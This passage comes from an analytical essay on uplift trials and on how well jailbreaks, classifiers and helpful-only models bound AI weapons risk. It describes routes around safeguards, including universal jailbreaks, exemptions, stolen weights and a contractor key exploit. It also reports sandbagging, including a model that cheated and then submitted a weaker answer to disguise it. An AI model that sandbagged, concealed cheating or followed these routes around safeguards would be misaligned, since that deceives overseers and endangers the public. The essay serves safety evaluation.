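|---|---|---|
| 5 points | The safeguarded model in the sourdough trial | 11% |
| 10 points | – | 30% |
| 17 points | Claude Sonnet 4 in the weapon acquisition trial | 68% |
| 38 points | Claude Opus 4 in the weapon acquisition trial | Over 99% |

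The trial could therefore rule out a jailbreak that gave people as much help as the unsafeguarded Opus 4 gave in the other trial. It could easily have missed one that gave them a quarter as much. A trial would need more than a hundred people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 points.

The difference between the two groups with models is better established, because it was statistically significant even in such a small trial. On the same assumptions, the helpful-only group must have outscored the jailbreak group by about 14 points or more. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, since small trials that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate it.

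So the trial is good evidence that the safeguards removed some of the uplift, but much weaker evidence that they removed all of it. If the helpful-only group beat the internet group by 30 points and the jailbreak group matched the internet group, the best estimate would be that the safeguards removed all 30 points. But the data would also be compatible with a true gain of 14 points from the jailbroken model, which would mean the safeguards removed only about half of the uplift.

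### Were the answers worse, or just harder to get?

Anthropic attributed the low scores to degraded answers, but the jailbreak group also had trouble at first accessing both the model and the jailbreak tool. Anthropic gave the group three days instead of two to make up for this, helped anyone who reported an error, and confirmed that the tool could get virology answers from the model.

If the participants used the whole extra day, they had more time than the other groups and still did no better than people with a search engine, which would strengthen the evidence that the jailbreak wasn't useful. If the extra day only replaced lost time, it gave them no advantage. Some people may also have given up on a faulty tool without reporting it and gone back to the internet, which would bring their scores closer to the internet group's even if the jailbroken answers were excellent.

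A fourth group could have separated these explanations. It would have used the helpful-only model, with the same tool applying the same jailbreak to participants' questions. Since this model would have answered anyway, any drop in scores would have come from the jailbreak and the inconvenience of the tool, not from refusals. Comparing the model's answers with and without the jailbreak would then show how much of the drop was due to answer quality. Researchers could also use the chat logs to check how often participants used the tool and what they did when it failed.

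In its account of the trial, Anthropic does not name the model or say whether participants were randomly assigned to groups. It also does not say whether the graders knew which group each plan came from, or whether the safeguarded model had classifiers or only refusal training. If the model had only refusal training, the trial provides little evidence about a product with both.

The main limitation of Anthropic's result is that the trial used a single jailbreak, which an expert had recently found and which may have been better or worse than the alternatives. An attacker who got poor answers from one jailbreak could try others and keep the best.

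### The Claude 3 trial

Anthropic compared the two versions in a 2024 trial of its Claude 3 models. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*, people who used the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate on harmful biological questions than people with only internet search, and they took less time. People who used the model with safeguards showed no change in accuracy or time.

A score alone doesn't measure the time saved. If two people write equally good plans and one finishes in half the time, the faster one has still had some help. An attacker could use the spare hours to check the plan or work on the next step.

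Anthropic had decided in advance to consult experts and review transcripts extensively if people below expert level were more than 25% more accurate with the model than with Google alone. The model did not reach this threshold. The model card does not give the number of participants or their scores, so readers cannot tell how close the result was or whether the small gain could have been due to chance.

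Gupta and colleagues list what appears to be the same trial among earlier studies. They describe 30 experts in three arms, using the standard version of Claude 3, a helpful-only version or no model, and summarise the result as no significant uplift. This is compatible with Anthropic's "minor uplift", because a small gain can easily fall short of statistical significance with 30 people, or ten per arm if the arms were equal.

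The two accounts differ in other respects. Anthropic describes a biological trial, while the list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. Anthropic's threshold concerned people below expert level, but the list gives 30 experts as participants. Gupta and colleagues also contradict their own list in the paper's main text, where they describe Anthropic's assessments as having no control groups. Anthropic's account is the better guide to the findings, though it leaves the size of the trial uncertain.

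In both the Claude 3 trial and the virus trial, the unsafeguarded model helped participants and the safeguarded one had no detectable effect. But the safeguarded groups faced different situations. The Claude 3 model card does not mention giving participants a jailbreak, so they probably had to deal with refusals by themselves. Anthropic later acknowledged that effective jailbreaks for most models were easy to find at the time, so a determined attacker might have got much more from the safeguarded Claude 3 than the participants did.

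The small uplift from the unsafeguarded model also left little for the safeguards to remove. The 2025 trial was a better test in this respect, because its helpful-only group did significantly better than the internet group.

### How much detail do jailbroken answers lose?

Researchers can also compare the answers directly, without asking anyone to write a plan. Anthropic did this with results from a public challenge in which red teamers tried to get a model protected by an earlier set of classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Each answer received points for specific details, such as a temperature or the type of procedure. Red teamers could see their scores and had to reach a passing score on each question.

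The table compares the average score of the jailbroken answers that passed with the average score of a helpful-only model's answers. The last column is the jailbroken score as a share of the helpful-only score.

| Question | Passing score | Jailbroken answers | Helpful-only answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
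| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |

On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers contained 59% to 75% as much of the expected detail as the helpful-only answers. On the second question, they contained slightly more.

Anthropic advises caution about these gaps because red teamers moved on to the next question as soon as they passed, so they had no reason to keep improving an answer. The scores support this explanation, since the jailbroken average was no more than 0.2 points above the passing score on six of the eight questions. Some red teamers might have produced better answers if the passing score had been higher.

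Stopping early explains less of the gap on the sixth question, where the average was 6.0, two points above the passing score but 3.6 points below the helpful-only average. This question had needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grading system. Few people got that far, and only four of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question answered all eight.

The scoring method also affected the comparison in both directions. The rubrics consisted of details that appeared often in helpful-only answers, so a jailbroken answer would get no credit for a correct but unusual detail, which made the jailbroken answers look worse. But the averages left out every answer that did not pass, which made the jailbroken answers look better. Red teamers also got feedback on their answers, which a real attacker would not get from Anthropic.

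Other red teaming has had similar results. In an earlier study of classifiers, none of the 405 invited red teamers found a jailbreak that drew out about as much detail as an unprotected model would give on most of the questions. When Anthropic later paid outsiders to find weaknesses, most of the jailbreaks they found produced highly degraded answers, though the company noted that the quality varied.

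Losing a third of the detail could remove much more than a third of the uplift. Suppose a good sourdough recipe has ten essential details. A search engine supplies five of them, a jailbroken model supplies the same five and one more, and a helpful-only model supplies nine. The jailbroken model supplies a third less detail than the helpful-only model, but its uplift over the search engine is three-quarters smaller, at one detail instead of four. In a small trial, people with the jailbroken model could easily look no better off than people with the internet.

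### Why the cost depends on the jailbreak

Researchers call the loss of quality from jailbreaking the "jailbreak tax". It is difficult to measure on dangerous questions, because checking whether a weapon recipe is correct requires expertise and may itself be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbreaking them.

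In one version of the experiment, researchers rewrote arithmetic problems so that the objects in them were bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse about 93% of them. To check that the rewriting had not made the problems confusing, they also wrote versions about harmless objects such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in the harmless version.

They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak removes:

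jailbreak tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without refusals

The calculation includes only questions the jailbroken model answered, so refusals do not count as wrong answers. If a model solves 90% of the problems normally and 60% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is one-third.

Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on models that are now old. The most damaging one reduced accuracy in mathematics by 92%, while others reduced accuracy by almost nothing, even when they got past refusals about as well. A jailbreak's success rate is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the answers it produces.

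This is a strong argument against generalising from Anthropic's virus trial. A trial with a jailbreak that is hard to use might find that J is close to C, while a trial of the same model with one that is easy to use might find that J is close to H. Both results would be correct, but only the second would describe the risk from an attacker who had found the easier jailbreak.

### Do newer models lose less?

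More recent evidence suggests that jailbreaks reduce models' capabilities less than they used to. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The questions came from five harmless multiple-choice sets, mostly about biology. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and used the best result for each jailbreak, since an attacker would look for the most effective approach.

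Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points) when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points). The losses differed partly because weaker models more often failed to work out what a complicated jailbroken prompt was asking, while stronger models could understand it and still answer the question.

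The average includes many jailbreaks that an attacker would have no reason to use. Most of the 28 could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and an attacker who had several working jailbreaks would not choose among them at random. The strongest one reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% and got past the classifiers on nearly all of the harmful test prompts. Zhu and colleagues also found that variants of this attack that evaded the classifiers more often did not produce worse answers. Developers therefore cannot count on stronger safeguards to force attackers to accept worse answers.

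Anthropic's position has changed accordingly. In May 2025, it counted the likely loss of quality from jailbreaking as a further reduction in risk, on top of the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. A year later, Zhu and colleagues recommended that safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release) not rely on jailbreaks making a model meaningfully less capable.

The new results do not show that the virus trial was wrong. Its participants used a model from 2025 or earlier, with a different jailbreak, to write a long plan. Choosing the right answer from a short list is much easier, and a model that has become worse at explaining a procedure might still recognise the correct option. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that required more reasoning. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on a set of difficult graduate-level science questions and by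 12.0% on a set that mainly tested recall. They call this pattern suggestive because it rests on only five sets of questions, which also differ in other ways.

The loss was larger still in a preliminary test in which the model had to carry out a biology task by itself over many steps. A selection of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues used a helpful-only version for this test, so the jailbreaks themselves, rather than refusals, probably caused most of the drop. A person spending two days on a plan with a jailbroken model might lose more than the 7.7% average suggests, especially if early mistakes carry over into later steps. But that person could also notice some mistakes and ask again, which a multiple-choice test does not allow.

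## Does a helpful-only model show the most a model can do?

Any estimate of how much safeguards or jailbreaks reduce a model's performance treats the helpful-only model's performance (H) as the maximum. If removing refusals leaves the model less skilled than the public version, H is too low, and so is the estimate of the risk without safeguards.

A helpful-only model can score lower than the refusal-trained version. In 2025, Anthropic found that the final, refusal-trained versions of its models outscored the helpful-only ones on one of two long automated tests about acquiring a virus. Anthropic's written account omits the helpful-only scores, but Opus 4 scored 0.83, and a helpful-only score of 0.79 would have missed the 0.80 threshold for Level 3 capability.

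A refusal-trained model can score higher in such a comparison only if it rarely refuses the questions. On the second test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused part of the task, so Anthropic used a helpful-only version for that part. The published score of 0.635 therefore combines results from both versions.

A helpful-only version might perform below the model's full ability because it comes from an earlier snapshot, it missed training that taught useful skills, removing refusals damaged other abilities, or it still gives weaker answers without openly refusing. Anthropic doesn't say which of these affected the virus test, and readers can't tell from the scores alone.

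### Earlier snapshots and missed training

A snapshot from March lacks whatever the main model learned between March and its release in June. Even a helpful-only version made in June can lack some of the main model's abilities, because one stage of training may teach several things. If the developer worried about sourdough uses the same stage to teach its model to decline baking questions and to check its arithmetic, a version that skips the stage will give the recipe but get the quantities wrong.

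Later snapshots aren't better at everything. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better on hacking or autonomous work.

With automated tests, a developer can test both helpful-only and safeguarded versions of a model instead of choosing one. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot, with or without refusal training.

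A trial with people needs a new group for every version. In the virus protocol trial, twelve biologists each had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview, or up to 192 hours in total. Testing five versions the same way would take sixty biologists and up to 960 hours, and experts would then have to grade sixty protocols.

Taking the highest result also works poorly with small groups, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually too high. Suppose five versions are equally good, each has ten participants, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. On average, the best group will beat the true mean by:

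excess = 1.16 × 15 ÷ √10 ≈ 5.5 points

The 1.16 is the average value of the largest of five draws from a standard normal distribution. An automated test can reduce this error by repeating each question many times, but a human trial would need more people.

Anthropic chose the snapshot for Mythos Preview's human trials based on automated scores and what its staff knew about the candidates, and judged its risk-relevant capabilities comparable to the released model's. This is sensible but only partly reassuring, because benchmark scores have poorly predicted what people achieve with a model's help. Two versions could do equally well on multiple-choice questions while one is much better at noticing, on the second day of a conversation, that the user has misunderstood the plan.

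Having experts question both the helpful-only and standard versions of a model is a cheaper way to look for such a gap. Deloitte's specialists did this for Anthropic in 2025 with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

Claude Mythos 5 had less of this protection because nobody compared its two versions directly. Anthropic used only the earlier, helpful-only version, even for the automated tests on known biological weapons. That version scored 0.77 on the first virus test, below the older Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earned points on the rubric. This is plausible, and a participant could have asked for the missing steps. But the final model might also have scored higher, as the final Opus 4 did on the same test.

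### Does removing refusals damage other abilities?

Researchers can edit an open model's weights to suppress refusals, and this usually does little damage to its performance on tests of knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six mid-sized models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects before and after such an edit. The largest change was a fall of 2.1 percentage points, and four models scored slightly higher afterwards.

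Reasoning seems to decline more. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a set of difficult reasoning problems. The models did worse after the edit in all but two cases, typically by 5–30% of their original score. A model that had solved 60% of the problems would then solve 42–57%.

The two results are compatible. The first study limited each answer to a few characters, so it mostly tested whether the model still knew the facts. A long solution gives a slightly damaged model more chances to go wrong, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Writing a plan over two days is closer to producing a long solution, although a participant can catch some of the model's mistakes.

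Removing refusals can also damage one ability while barely changing others. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), it changed scores for knowledge, common sense and following instructions by at most one point, but lowered the score on a truthfulness test by 7.1 points. A developer that checked only the first three might have missed the damage.

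The same edit was also incomplete. It raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 14.5% to 55.5%, so more than two-fifths still failed. A trial that used this model as its "helpful-only" version would have measured something between S and H.

Developers can usually do better, because they can retrain a model instead of editing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) rewarded a model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. Some damage to a model's abilities is therefore avoidable, but a developer has to check for it.

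Even a small loss of capability can matter when a result is close to a limit, as Opus 4's was in the weapon acquisition trial. Participants averaged 63% with the helpful-only version. If that version lowered their scores by a tenth, they would have averaged 70%, which was the limit, with the finished model without refusals. Nobody has shown that the loss was that large, and the losses measured in edited open models may not apply to a version that Anthropic trained itself.

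### Holding back without refusing

A model can also give a weak answer where it might have refused, and a count of refusals would not include that answer. The criminal-law study found a mild form of this when researchers asked models to summarise court material. The original model toned down or left out unpleasant content in 12.3% of its summaries. After the researchers removed the model's refusals, the figure fell to 3.7%, so some of the softening remained.

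Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that developers could cause it by accident if they train away only a model's explicit refusals. A model rewarded for never refusing might learn to give instructions that don't work instead. Participants would then score badly, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the model knew little about the subject.

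Anthropic has looked for sandbagging in several models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it had another model grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate errors and unhelpfulness. Researchers then read the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging.

Anthropic also looked for abilities that seemed to disappear during training. On eight of about 200 tasks, at least one later snapshot scored clearly lower than an earlier one. Three of the eight were weapons-related tasks that later refusal-trained snapshots often refused, and the helpful-only snapshot scored highly on all three, as it should. The drops on another three had explanations unrelated to refusals. The remaining two tasks were also weapons-related, but the models rarely refused them. Anthropic did not clearly understand why the scores had fallen, but thought harmless variation in behaviour was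 the likely cause.

A third check suppressed the signals inside Opus 4.6 associated with refusing and with recognising a test. If the model had been holding back, its scores should have risen, but they didn't change significantly on either of two sets of questions about laboratory work. However, these were ordinary biology questions, so the model was unlikely to hold back on them anyway.

In the check on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's grading model flagged none of the 597 biology transcripts from a helpful-only version. If the transcripts were independent, this would put the rate of detectable sandbagging below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. One transcript from the final model, on an AI research task, showed something close to sandbagging. The model had found a way to cheat and submitted a less accurate answer to make the cheating look less suspicious.

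Mythos 5 gave more cause for doubt. Anthropic found eight transcripts, out of 1,700 biology transcripts from its helpful-only version, in which the model's written reasoning raised the possibility of refusing or making less effort. In six, the model then tried properly. In the other two, from a test about getting DNA orders past safety screening, the reasoning included an intention not to pursue evasion too hard. It is unclear whether the answers were worse, because models also limit evasion for purely technical reasons.

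Anthropic thinks the effect on its conclusions was small. The model generally helped even when it expressed concern in its reasoning, and it tended to point out the weaknesses in its own work, so experts would probably have noticed and pushed further. Some of the most important evidence came from harmless tasks, such as the crop disease exercise, which gave the model no reason to hold back. This last argument is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the model held back. The sample came from automated tests, so it isn't direct evidence about the conversations in the human trial.

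All these transcript checks can catch only what appears in the text. Anthropic acknowledged that sufficiently subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected" by its assessment of Opus 4.6, though it thought current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without ever mentioning it.

Clinical psychologists test for faked memory problems with questions that have two options each. Someone who guesses should get about half right, so someone who gets only a tenth right must know the answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the correct answers, so the test would not reliably expose them. The paper calls methods for detecting sandbagging underdeveloped and notes that most try to recover the hidden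 ability instead.

### Training the model for the dangerous task

A more demanding test is to train the model further on the dangerous subject, as a capable attacker would. This can add skill as well as remove refusals. It may also recover abilities the model was hiding, since training rewards correct answers.

OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that safety tests of an open model should cover the ways a malicious group could feasibly modify it.

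Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, to use a web browser better and to answer biology questions, including questions about finding errors in laboratory protocols. They then tested the model without human participants.

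The largest change came on written questions about the stages of a biological attack. The released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model remained below the expert baseline of 54% on finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had created training material for that skill.

OpenAI also compared the retrained gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3, a more capable OpenAI model whose weights are private. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point better on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold, so these results supported publishing gpt-oss. OpenAI's advisory group agreed that the retrained model did not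 reach High capability.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test questions and browsing rarely helped, further training made little difference. The biology result is fairly good news for trials with helpful-only models, because it suggests that in 2025 a helpful-only version with good web search already had most of the biological ability that OpenAI's further training could bring out.

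The result may not hold for other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before release, which left less for an attacker to add, and a less thoroughly trained model might gain more. The "worst case" in the paper's title is also only the worst that one well-equipped team produced. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the true maximum, because their training sets were fairly small and their software tools simple. They did not try restoring the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

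### When is the result an upper bound?

The answer depends partly on whether the attacker can change the model. Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only version of o3 as an approximate upper bound on what someone could get from o3 through jailbreaks, but for gpt-oss they retrained the model. The difference makes sense because an attacker who can reach o3 only through OpenAI's service can, at best, get it to answer everything. If the weights are public or stolen, an attacker can also train the model further, and a helpful-only result doesn't measure what that training could add.

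If a model stays on its developer's computers, researchers can reasonably treat the result of a helpful-only trial as an upper bound on the model's uplift under three conditions. The helpful-only version must do at least as well as the final model on related tasks that neither refuses. Its transcripts should show almost no refusals or deliberately weak answers. Participants need as much time, skill and software as the attackers in question. Otherwise the result may be a bound only for, for example, novices with two days and no specialist tools, and a better-equipped group could get more from the same model.

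How far a result falls from the threshold also matters. Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained "well below" the capability needed to run an influence campaign by itself. A result that far below the threshold can still hold if testing moderately underestimated the model. The Opus 4 trial result was too close to the threshold for that. It was a better estimate of unsafeguarded risk than a trial with the public model would have given, but it was not an upper bound.

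An underestimate matters much less when the result is already alarming. If participants with a weakened helpful-only version produce a workable plan, the developer doesn't need to know whether the finished model would have helped them produce a better one.

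## How is a trial on an unsafeguarded model turned into a risk estimate for the public product?

If participants gain little even from a helpful-only model, the estimate for the public product is nearly finished, because safeguards would only reduce an already small uplift. Anthropic reasons this way about its weaker models. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) concludes that models such as Claude Sonnet 4 add little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them.

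If the helpful-only model helps a lot, or nobody can rule that out, the developer has to estimate how much of that help malicious users could still get from the public product. The developer lists the ways an attacker could regain the unsafeguarded model's level of help. For each one, it judges how likely an attacker is to succeed, how long the access would last and how much worse the answers would be than the helpful-only model's.

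Anthropic published a worked example in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers. It set out to identify the most likely paths to catastrophic harm from AI-assisted weapons and put significant obstacles in the way. Its baseline was a world in which attackers had only the kinds of tools available in 2023. Anthropic did not calculate a risk figure, and wrote that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about this kind of harm.

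### The routes back to unsafeguarded help

Anthropic assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would be pursuing one of the weapons its classifiers covered. A jailbreak that worked only once would be of little use to such a novice, so Anthropic worried most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, and particularly about those that leave the answers detailed and accurate.

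The table lists Anthropic's seven routes and the support it published for each judgement.

| Route | Judgement in May 2025 | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| A publicly known universal jailbreak | Most likely route; available one day in five to ten, or less | Red teaming and classifier tests, but no calculation of the figure |
| A universal jailbreak the attacker finds alone | Unlikely | Red-teaming hours, and a judgement that others would find it soon |
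| A universal jailbreak bought privately | Unlikely | A judgement about black markets, which Anthropic pays firms to watch |
| A vetted exemption, obtained or stolen | Unlikely | A description of the vetting |
| Weights the attacker steals | Unlikely | A description of the security |
| Weights someone else steals and shares | Unlikely | The same, and a judgement that Anthropic would notice |
| Harmless-looking questions | Unlikely | A description of what the classifiers are for |

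Anthropic published measurements only for jailbreaks. Its other judgements depend on vetting, security and monitoring working as intended. Some of this is unavoidable, since nobody can run a controlled trial of theft. Anthropic also described its security measures as protecting the weights only against non-state attackers. A government that stole the weights could pass them on to a novice.

### What did the classifiers block?

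Before the release, Anthropic ran the classifiers on several collections of prompts and answers, and counted how often they blocked one or the other.

| Material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| An internal biology uplift trial | 100% |
| The Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a benchmark of questions related to dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| 25 harmful biology questions reworded with known jailbreaks (10,000 examples) | 99.7% |
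| Attacks that had worked on an early version of the classifiers | 98.3% |

The two benchmark figures are lower because both WMDP and the virology test leave out the questions that Anthropic most wanted to block. A classifier that blocked every question in both would also block a lot of ordinary biology. However, the figures don't show whether an attacker could assemble something useful from the answers that got through.

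The 100% figure is the closest link between the uplift trial and the public product, but Anthropic got it by replaying the participants' questions after the trial, and those participants had not been trying to get past the classifiers. In a live trial, a participant whose first question failed would have tried another.

The last two rows are better evidence about attackers. Even there, at 99.7%, about 30 of the 10,000 examples got through, and an attacker who found one of them would presumably use it again. The final row covers attacks that had drawn out at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer. An older system that had survived thousands of hours of red teaming blocked 93.1% of these attacks, so the new system did better on this test. Both tests use known attacks, so they are weak evidence about new ones.

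For new attacks, Anthropic relied on human red teamers in its public challenge. The four who succeeded on all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after succeeding on seven, they needed at least three more hours for the eighth. But the classifiers in the public product were smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer legitimate questions, so they may have been easier to beat.

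### How long would a jailbreak last?

Anthropic expected strong public jailbreaks to be available at most 10% to 20% of the time. It showed no calculation, but one new jailbreak a month, fixed in three to six days, would give that range. Availability depends as much on how quickly jailbreaks are fixed as on how hard they are to find. If each monthly jailbreak took three weeks to fix, one would be available 70% of the time.

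Anthropic had measured part of the repair process. It split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into an earlier and a later half, generated variations on the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and testing took one or two hours, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless questions, including 21.5% of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

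Anthropic expected that it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. These times start when the company learns of the problem, so an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret can use it for longer.

One day in ten, or about 36 days a year, also differs from one attacker in ten, the fraction f in the earlier sourdough calculation. If those days came in one run, an attacker could get a month of uninterrupted help and everyone else that year might get none. If they were scattered, many attackers could get an occasional day of help, and a patient one could save dozens of questions for it.

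A central disagreement is how much an attacker gains from a single day with a working jailbreak. Anthropic thinks attackers would benefit far more from sustained advice than from short interactions, but said it had no confident view of how dangerous short interactions are. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) finds it plausible that one conversation could provide substantial uplift, because an attacker might be stuck on only one or two specific problems. If so, the share of days with a working jailbreak would greatly understate the risk.

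Anthropic's further assumption, that jailbreaks make the answers worse, has become weaker for newer models, as Zhu and colleagues found.

### What had changed by February 2026?

Anthropic had considered public jailbreaks the main danger, but nine months later it had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak of its new classifiers since May 2025. The firms it paid to search private forums had found none either, although Anthropic acknowledged that they might have failed to get into the right forums.

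Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, did find some privately, as did other red teamers. More than a hundred people a month took part, for rewards of up to $45,000. Anthropic fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks, but the repairs took longer than it had hoped, and it did not publish the repair times. Its 2025 estimate therefore probably overstated how often public jailbreaks would appear and understated how long it would take to fix one.

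Exemptions had meanwhile become a larger route around the classifiers. One life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 users without classifiers, and a few hundred other people also had exemptions. Anthropic also offered a version without required classifiers to US government users with security clearances. In November 2025, it began exempting individual employees at large organisations instead of the whole organisation. It now called misuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible", and expected to grant more exemptions.

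Anthropic had also reduced its emphasis on checking past conversations for jailbreaks, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. In 2025, these checks had been one of its ways of detecting jailbreaks in use.

The first step of the estimate was also out of date. Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6, but for weapon acquisition it listed the 2.53 ratio from Claude Opus 4. It said it reserves uplift trials, which cost more than automated tests, for models below the frontier, where the result could decide which safeguards a model needs. Opus 4.6 was getting the stronger safeguards anyway. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it means the risk estimate uses an uplift figure from an older and probably less helpful model.

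Anthropic rated the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Six months later, it changed that rating.

### The contractors without classifiers

The February assessment had missed a large group of people: the contractors Anthropic pays to talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological classifiers had not run on any of these conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

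According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access, roughly five times as many as the commercial exemptions covered in February, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

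The contractors may not have had a helpful-only model, but without classifiers, a widely known jailbreak might have been enough to get past any refusals.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

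This is fairly good evidence that the gap did not lead to an attack, but weaker evidence that nobody got useful help, because a search for harmful content could miss a series of harmless-looking questions. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument again depends on how much an attacker can learn in a short conversation.

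The disclosure damages the method more than the result. Anthropic had listed the routes to unsafeguarded help and judged each one, but the contractor platforms were not on the list. The company now rates the risk in February as "low" instead of "very low", and sees an increased chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us". Red teaming the classifiers would not have found this gap, because the classifiers were not running there.

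A second incident on the same platforms shows why detection matters. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been open for several weeks.

### What have outsiders checked?

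Outside review of these estimates has been limited. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered a different part of the February report, about AI speeding up research. METR saw some non-public material and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of that risk as very low. The review is not direct evidence about the weapons section, but it shows that an outsider with access can disagree with one of these ratings.

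Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an external review of a risk report. It had not requested one for the August report when The Next Web covered it. thezvi recommends asking for one next time, and also notes that the UK's AI safety institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If so, a month with few bug bounty findings is weak evidence of what a skilled team could find.

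In the August report, Anthropic did estimate a related risk, the development of new biological weapons. According to thezvi, it estimated a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced group would try, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody would then use the weapon or release it by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would be consistent with about ten such groups.

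The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and all of the inputs are judgements. thezvi thinks several of them are too low and objects that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. An uplift trial is meant to help estimate that chance, but a score on a written plan doesn't convert directly into a probability of making a weapon.

Real misuse could provide another check. Anthropic (2026) reviewed abuse between December 2025 and August 2026 and tried to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of attackers' work. The review covers post-mitigation uplift outside a trial, but only for the attackers Anthropic caught.

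### Turning red-teaming time into uplift

Anthropic argued from red teaming that jailbreaks take a lot of work, but did not say how much needing 50 hours of work reduces the risk. This was a general problem at the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

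*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by researchers at Redwood Research, the UK's AI safety institute and elsewhere, offers one way to make this estimate. It treats safeguards as something that uses up an attacker's time. An attacker has a limited number of days, and any spent on jailbreaking can't be spent on the weapon.

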